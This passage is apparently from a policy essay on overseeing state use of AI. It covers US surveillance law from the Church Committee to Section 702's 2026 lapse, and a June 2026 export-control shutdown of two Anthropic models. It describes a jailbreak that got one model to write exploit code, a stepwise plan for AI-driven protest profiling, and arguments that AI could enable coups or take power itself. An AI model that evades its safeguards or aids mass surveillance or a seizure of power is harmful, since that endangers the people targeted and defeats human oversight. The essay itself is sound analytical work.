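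King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care program only because a federal law made factories report their emissions publicly, whether or not they had joined. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record exists for military or intelligence uses of AI. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the two aircraft crashes were impossible to hide, and each brought outside pressure for change. Secret misuse of an AI model may not cause a visible event that creates such pressure.

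Those industries were also trying to prevent events nobody wanted. A reactor owner loses its plant in a meltdown, and an airline loses its passengers and reputation in a crash. Limits on AI use, by contrast, concern things a customer does on purpose. Peer review among suppliers gives a customer such as the Pentagon no reason to ask for less.

Boeing's military work shows that a state's scrutiny of what it buys depends on who bears the harm. Boeing had put an earlier version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling on the controls. A state can be demanding about defects that endanger its own crews, but it has much less reason to object to a surveillance tool that works as ordered, because the people at risk are the ones under surveillance.

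## American surveillance law: whether a state can bind itself

Boeing needed the FAA's certificate to sell an airliner, but an intelligence agency needs no such approval to watch its own country's residents. The main objection to outside enforcement is that the state may itself misuse AI, and American surveillance law offers about fifty years of evidence on that objection. Congress has restrained the agencies by statute since 1978, and they have repeatedly broken the rules. Courts, inspectors and legislators have corrected many of the breaches, usually years late.

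### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate set up an inquiry the next month under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. His committee spent 1975 reading intelligence agencies' files and questioning their officials, and published its final report in April 1976.

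CIA staff opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, and built an index of almost 1.5 million names from them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies without a warrant. The FBI held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters. Under a secret programme called COINTELPRO, it also tried to break up marriages, get people sacked and set political groups against one another. Agents bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 the bureau sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

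The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, had let agencies gather political intelligence. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard a colleague ask whether the work was lawful or ethical. The telegraph companies could have ended the NSA's programme by refusing to hand over their customers' telegrams, but it ran for thirty years.

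### The 1978 act and its court

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the phone line or other facility to be monitored. The chief justice picks the court's members from sitting federal judges, so the president cannot choose or dismiss them.

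The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it received almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Its defenders replied that the judges sent many applications back for changes and that government lawyers dropped weak ones before filing. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right, because the court published almost none of its rulings.

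The executive could also go around the court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court's approval. The 1978 act made unauthorised surveillance a crime, but prosecutors charged nobody over it after The New York Times exposed the programme in 2005. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of the surveillance in modified form and shielded the phone companies from lawsuits.

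### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The first one they published was an order from the surveillance court requiring a branch of the phone company Verizon to hand over, every day, records of all its customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. The NSA had similar orders for other companies. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans.

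The phone records programme is a difficult case for anyone who trusts judges to limit surveillance. The court had approved it under a law that let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. It accepted that practically everyone's call records were relevant, because a search of the whole collection might reveal a terrorist's contacts. The executive ran the programme, the court renewed it about every 90 days, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew of it. The public could read the statute but had no way of knowing that the court had interpreted it this way.

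The court did restrict the programme for months in 2009, after learning that the NSA had been checking each day's calls against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. But the programme ended only after the public learned of it. In 2015 an appeals court held that the statute had never authorised collection on that scale, and within a month Congress voted to end the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had already reported that it could not find one terrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference.

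### How Section 702 works

Snowden's documents also described surveillance under Section 702 of the 2008 law. That section lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person.

Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification. It describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments, and sets rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected data. If the court approves, analysts can select a foreigner abroad and order a company to hand over the messages linked to that person's email address or phone number. The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's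 *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The agencies had about 600 targets in 2025 under orders that require probable cause.

The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the government stores the cousin's replies. FBI staff may then search the stored messages for the cousin's name. They would normally need a warrant to get those messages from the cousin's email provider, but they need only approval inside the FBI to search what the government already holds.

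The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) defends the programme as one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained NSA information from it. The report also repeats the board's earlier judgment that Section 702 would be poorly suited to repeating the abuses of the 1970s, since it forbids targeting anyone in the United States. That is a fair point about collection, but the worst breaches have come from searches of messages already collected. Three appeals courts have held that agencies may collect Americans' messages incidentally while targeting foreigners abroad. In February 2025 a trial court in New York became the first to hold that searching those messages for an American's communications generally requires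 a warrant. The case then returned to the appeals court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

### Improper FBI searches before and after the reforms

FBI staff may search the data for an American only if specific facts suggest that the search will produce foreign intelligence. From about 2016, lawyers in the National Security Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) found more and more searches that failed this test. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that many staff misunderstood the rule. Because a tool let them search many names at once, a single bad decision led to many improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against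 unreasonable searches. It noted that the FBI, unlike the CIA and NSA, did not make its staff write down a reason for each search on an American.

The FBI adopted that requirement in 2019, but the breaches continued. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches in the years up to early 2021. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing and, in one batch, for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A search of stored messages is much less harmful than a campaign to destroy somebody's life, but the Church Committee had also found the FBI targeting protesters and people active in politics.

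In 2021 and 2022 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and required approval for large batches of searches and for searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists. An FBI statement published by HSToday gives the FBI's internal audit results from before and after these changes. DOJ lawyers later produced a more complete figure.

| Period | Searches that followed the rules | Who checked |
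|---|---|---|
| Before the 2021–22 reforms | About 82 per cent | FBI auditors |
| After those reforms | 96 per cent | FBI auditors |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | 98.66 per cent | DOJ lawyers, who reviewed every search that the FBI had identified as concerning an American |

The number of searches fell even more steeply. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, counts 119,383 FBI searches on Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. If the latest error rate still held in 2025, about 100 of that year's searches broke the rules.

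The improvement is real, but it can't be measured as precisely as the figures suggest. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warns that earlier audits covered only some offices and that one person could distort the totals. In the first half of 2021, for example, the FBI ran almost 3.2 million searches on Americans, and one employee looking for victims of a Russian cyber attack ran nearly all of them in a few batches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not recheck individual searches and had only one year of data after the latest reforms. Searches on sensitive subjects also rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

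Officials told both watchdogs that the reforms have also led some staff to avoid justified searches, because of the paperwork and the fear of discipline, and that they might miss a threat as a result. An employee who runs an improper search immediately loses access to the raw data while the bureau reviews the case. Neither the FBI nor the DOJ has studied how often staff avoid justified searches. The officials' complaint suggests that penalties change behaviour inside an intelligence agency when inspectors read every record and the person who made the search faces the consequences.

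### The 2024 renewal and the 2026 lapse

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, so the agencies must regularly ask Congress to renew it. In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years. The new law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every FBI search on an American in advance and the DOJ to audit each one within 180 days. It also barred political appointees from approving sensitive searches and largely banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

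The same law widened the range of companies that must cooperate with the programme and added drug trafficking to its permitted purposes. The surveillance court refused the first certification on drugs in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not state clearly enough when the agencies could use information about Americans. The court approved a corrected version in April.

When the authority came up for renewal in April 2026, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year extension or the 18-month one that President Trump wanted. Congress then extended it by ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). The two chambers agreed on another 45-day extension, which the House approved 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

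Support then fell further. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) attributes the loss of Democratic votes to Trump's decision to put Bill Pulte, a housing finance official loyal to him, briefly in charge of the intelligence agencies. In early June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). A short extension failed in the House on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired the next day.

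Collection continued anyway, because the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, notes that the court renewed the certifications on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. The chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, both Republicans, asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could provoke the same conflict over presidential power as Bush's programme did.

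In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the authority. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees supported renewing it before the newly elected Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others insisted on major reforms first. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the annual defence bill without a full debate. Congress had not settled the matter by late November.

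The lapse shows that a legislature can refuse the executive a power the executive badly wants, even when the president's party controls both chambers. But an expiry date is a slow restraint if the programme can run for nine months after the law expires.

### When the government can buy what it may not demand

A warrant rule for Section 702 would not cover information that an agency buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar histories, collected by ordinary phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to do so. In a report released in 2023, a panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence acknowledged that commercial data can reveal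 sensitive information that agencies once could obtain only through targeted surveillance, if at all.

Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a protest outside a federal building. The quantities in this example are invented, but each step uses public data or data that brokers sell.

1. The agency buys a month of location records for the city. Each record gives a phone's advertising number, a place and a time, but no name.
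2. It picks out the phones that were outside the building between two and four o'clock, and finds 4,000.
3. It looks up where each phone spends the night and matches the address with property and voter records, which gives it a probable name.
4. It checks where each phone went during the rest of the month. Some went to a mosque every Friday, others to a cancer clinic or a union office.
5. An AI model reads each person's public posts, writes a short profile and ranks all 4,000 by how likely they seem to organise another protest.

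If an analyst needed two hours for each person, profiling all 4,000 would take 8,000 hours, or about four people working for a year. Few agencies would commit that much staff time to one protest. At 50 cents a profile, an AI model could do the work for $2,000, perhaps overnight, and the agency could repeat it after every protest in every large city. No judge would have to find that any of the 4,000 had done anything wrong, and none of the profiling would appear in the Section 702 figures.

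Leaving names out of location data offers little protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. An agency would still face some legal limits. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how Americans exercise their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. Intelligence agencies also have internal rules on commercial data, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them.

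This is the main weakness of an "any lawful use" term. If the agency's lawyers consider each step legal, the supplier has agreed to all five, though the result is the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic's contract limit was meant to prevent. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

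AI may also make the rules on data the government already holds harder to apply. FISA defines a search as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve information. That definition fits an FBI analyst who types in a name better than it fits an AI model that reads a whole store of messages and reports anyone who seems suspicious, because in the AI's case nobody has entered a term for an auditor to check. A court could still treat the AI's review as a search, but the agency would probably have to disclose the practice first.

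### Whether AI removes the officials who refuse

Government officials have sometimes stopped an abuse by refusing to take part. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan for more burglaries and mail opening, then withdrew it within days because the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, objected. In 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of Bush's secret surveillance programme as lawful. Comey and the FBI's director prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme.

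Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company might seize power with very few helpers. The report also warns that a developer could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that the whole government uses, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. It focuses on future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack.

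The argument applies to surveillance well before it applies to coups. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million, and any of them could have leaked a file or warned a neighbour. An agency that uses AI for the reading and ranking needs far fewer people and so has fewer potential whistleblowers.

Human refusal was never a very dependable check. Thousands of officials and company employees took part in the programmes that the Church Committee exposed, and most kept quiet. Hoover objected to Nixon's plan largely to protect the FBI, and had run COINTELPRO for years. The check that AI might remove is therefore less valuable, but a programme with 5,000 participants still has many more people who might refuse or expose it than one with five.

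AI could also refuse illegal orders if developers train it to, and it has no career or family to threaten. Computers keep logs, which inspectors can read more easily than they can question 5,000 people. But these protections depend on who controls the training and the logs. A government that can order suppliers to remove refusals, or keep the logs to itself, could replace reluctant employees with AI that obeys.

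A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post on the forum LessWrong doubts that a plotter could control the AI, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry out the seizure of power and could not easily use people to keep them in check. Systems with goals of their own might then take power for themselves. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

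A coup would also require control of streets, ports and police stations, which AI software alone cannot provide, and American states have their own police and courts. That scenario therefore remains speculative. Cheaper surveillance with fewer witnesses requires much less, and is the stronger reason to build checks that do not depend on an official's conscience.

### The case for divided enforcement

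State abuses were worst when agencies had the least outside supervision, and companies helped with several of them, so the record is a poor reason to leave limits on AI to companies. Without outside enforcement, an agency that uses AI would be the only judge of its own conduct, as the FBI was under Hoover. Other parts of the state eventually exposed or reduced every programme described here. A Senate committee documented COINTELPRO, an appeals court and Congress ended the mass collection of phone records, and DOJ lawyers and the surveillance court forced the FBI to change its searches.

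These facts support dividing enforcement among several bodies. A court can approve surveillance in advance, inspectors can read the records afterwards, and a legislature can change the law or let it expire. An agency may capture or deceive one of them, but it is harder to capture or deceive all of them for long. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the FBI's improper searches, and concludes that several bodies must keep watching because one good year does not prove the problem is over.

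The reply is less comfortable when one asks who discovered each abuse.

| Abuse | How it first came to light | What the state then did |
|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO, from 1956 | Activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971 | The Church Committee investigated, and the attorney general issued new rules |
| Surveillance without court approval, from 2001 | The New York Times, 2005 | Congress allowed much of it in modified form |
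| Mass collection of phone records, from 2001 | USA Today, 2006, then Snowden's documents, 2013 | An appeals court ruled it unlawful, and Congress ended it |
| Improper FBI searches, rising from about 2016 | DOJ audits | The surveillance court and Congress imposed tighter rules |

Of these cases, the official system uncovered only the FBI searches on its own. Burglars, journalists or a leaker exposed the others, which inspectors should have found. The FBI case is encouraging because it is the most recent and the only one in which auditors regularly checked records of actual use. Even so, eight years passed between the first signs of trouble and the 2024 law. *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes an earlier finding by an inspector general that the FBI's lawyers and their DOJ overseers disagreed about what the search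 rules meant, and that poor communication delayed reports to the court.

Punishment has been weaker than detection. Two senior FBI officials were convicted in 1980 of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned both the next year. Victims have struggled to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, and the government kept secret whose messages it intercepted. FBI employees now face discipline for improper searches, but nobody fines the agency, and the officials who design a programme are seldom punished for it.

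The president can also weaken some of the watchdogs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left the board without enough members to act, so its 2026 report on Section 702 carries only the staff's authority. The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the bureau told staff that the office would become part of another division. The office's head resigned the next month. FBI leaders also considered letting non-lawyer supervisors approve some searches on Americans. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that they decided against it but kept the option open.

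The institutions that the president cannot dismiss held up better. The surveillance court rejected the drug certification during the same months, and Congress let Section 702 expire the following year. Neither the court nor Congress has comparable power over an agency that buys location data, because the purchase needs no judge's approval and no law that Congress must renew.

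## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models: state action without a dedicated statute

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Congress has passed no law on when the government may withdraw an AI model, so the department used its power over exports. It lifted the order 18 days later. The executive, which was the party that needed restraint in the surveillance cases, was the enforcer here, and it acted alone against a company it was already fighting in court.

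### The order of 2 June and Amodei's proposal

In April Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find software flaws made a wider release too risky. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews of such models, then dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review system.

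The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the order creates no mandatory licence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some models for national security risks before release, under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

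On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules on AI like those for aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the company had earlier backed only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed the worst of them. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

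A public agency or private bodies authorised by the government could run the tests. If private bodies ran them, developers should not choose and pay their own testers, as chemical companies did with their auditors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A rich company can afford tests more easily than a small rival, though a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers. The proposal also governs only what developers release, so an agency could still use an approved model for mass surveillance, a danger Amodei discusses separately in the same essay.

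### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that pass most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their software. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

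After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

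The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The statement did not mention any earlier request to withdraw the model.

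Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the tests, and the government has not published the assessment behind its order.

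The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs export controls, declined to confirm this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz could not determine what the company had done to satisfy him (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

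Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. No statute required them, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was offline.

### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict a single company's exports without publishing a rule.

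1. BIS identifies an item within its jurisdiction. Its rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use other items.
2. It finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names six, including China and Russia, and adds a few others, such as Iran and North Korea.
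3. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that specified transfers now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once.
4. The company must apply for a licence before it sends the item abroad, passes it on within a foreign country or releases the technology to a foreigner in the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption that it will refuse them.

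Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The 2018 act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter turned a rule about military intelligence in about ten countries into a ban on foreigners everywhere, including in Britain and Canada.

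It is also doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. A customer of Fable 5 types a request and receives an answer, but never gets a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

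The department could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained of. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although experts can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the programmer's original code from it. The article argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of copying an AI model through its answers should not make access to the model one either.

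Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. He considers the legal authority plausible on its face. But this argument supports controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick had barred foreigners from all of the models' answers.

### Reasons, appeals and the courts

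Lutnick did not say in his letter why the restriction was necessary. The rule requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk but not to explain that finding to the company. Other departments did not check the finding either. Kessler told the House committee that State, Defense and Energy officials review licence applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter.

The bureau's rules on *Appeals and Judicial Review* give an affected company 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who must issue a written decision with reasons but has no fixed deadline. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the under secretary's decision is final. Anthropic would therefore have had to ask Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior.

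Companies have less recourse in court against export-control orders than against most federal agency decisions. The 2018 act (text on govinfo) exempts most export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted, but such claims are harder to win. The government may also show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

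Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. Judges have ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk but not on the June order, so the department that issued the order can try the same method again.

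### What the government has added since

The order affected other developers before the voluntary framework was ready. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the tests, or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who could read it. In September, after a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, the administration had agreed to release documents. It then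 declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Kessler's testimony to the House committee supports this. When Ami Bera, a Democratic member, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. In June the government went from a disputed private request to a worldwide shutdown within days, skipping the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

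### Was the order justified?

The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release and needed no new law. Such speed matters if an AI model can help criminals break into a hospital's computers, because Congress may take years to pass a statute. Waiting can be deadly, as it was when the FAA left the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. A regulator that acts early on disputed evidence will sometimes look foolish, but it will also prevent some disasters. The legal scholar Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response.

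Acting quickly probably did little for safety. If other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, attackers lost almost nothing, and a letter to an American company could not withdraw Kimi K2.7. The ban did more harm to defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that over a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it because it had taken the best models from the people who repair software. Allied governments also lost access to Mythos, which they were using to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, in Memorandum 11, the administration had told its own agencies to make sure no supplier could cut them off in the same way.

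Critics suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying to exclude the company since February, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but called it "cartoonish" either way. Ball found it especially odd that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

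Other evidence weighs against a grudge. The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had little to gain from its ruin. Officials also put pressure on OpenAI, though with a request rather than an order. InfoQ (2026) reports that Sacks publicly expressed hope that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible. It returned within three weeks. Favouritism remains unproven, but the department made it impossible to rule out by acting in private and giving no reasons. Even when officials are honest, acting this way encourages companies to court the government. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies to spend time and money competing for political favours instead of building better products.

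Some observers blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, attributed the order to Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The security researcher Peter Girnus made a similar point in Kahn's piece, saying that if a firm describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

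They have a point, since Anthropic had called a model too dangerous for general release and should have expected officials to worry about a way round its safeguards. But its warnings were a reason to write the rules it had asked for, and they do not excuse an order without stated reasons. Blaming the company that gave the warning is also bad policy. Regulators learn much of what they know about a new model from its developer, and a developer that expects candour to lead to a shutdown will test or disclose less. A cyber lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the episode might discourage companies from cooperating with the government at all.

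### What a fair power to block a model would need

A statute could let the government act almost as quickly and much less arbitrarily. It would first have to define what makes a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Companies should not write the standard they are judged by, but a public agency could adapt these measures and publish the threshold. It could keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them.

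The agency would also have to support its decision with written evidence. It cannot publish a working jailbreak, because attackers would use it, but it can give the details to the developer, which needs them to fix the safeguard. Independent testing would make the evidence more credible. CAISI has the expertise, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff would have to contradict their own secretary to say an order was mistaken.

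Notice and appeal rights need not stop the government from acting quickly in an emergency. When the FAA immediately suspends a certificate on safety grounds, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. On the same timetable, Anthropic could have had a first ruling by 19 June from a body that did not report to Lutnick. In less urgent cases, the agency could give a developer several days to respond before the order takes effect.

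Equal treatment would require the agency to test comparable models from every developer. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had done so (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If a jailbroken Fable 5 can do only what GPT-5.5 does anyway, a consistent rule restricts both models or neither. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt new releases across the industry. If the government had to apply that standard to every developer, it would quickly find out whether Anthropic was right, and a president who wanted to punish one company would have to shut down its competitors' products too.

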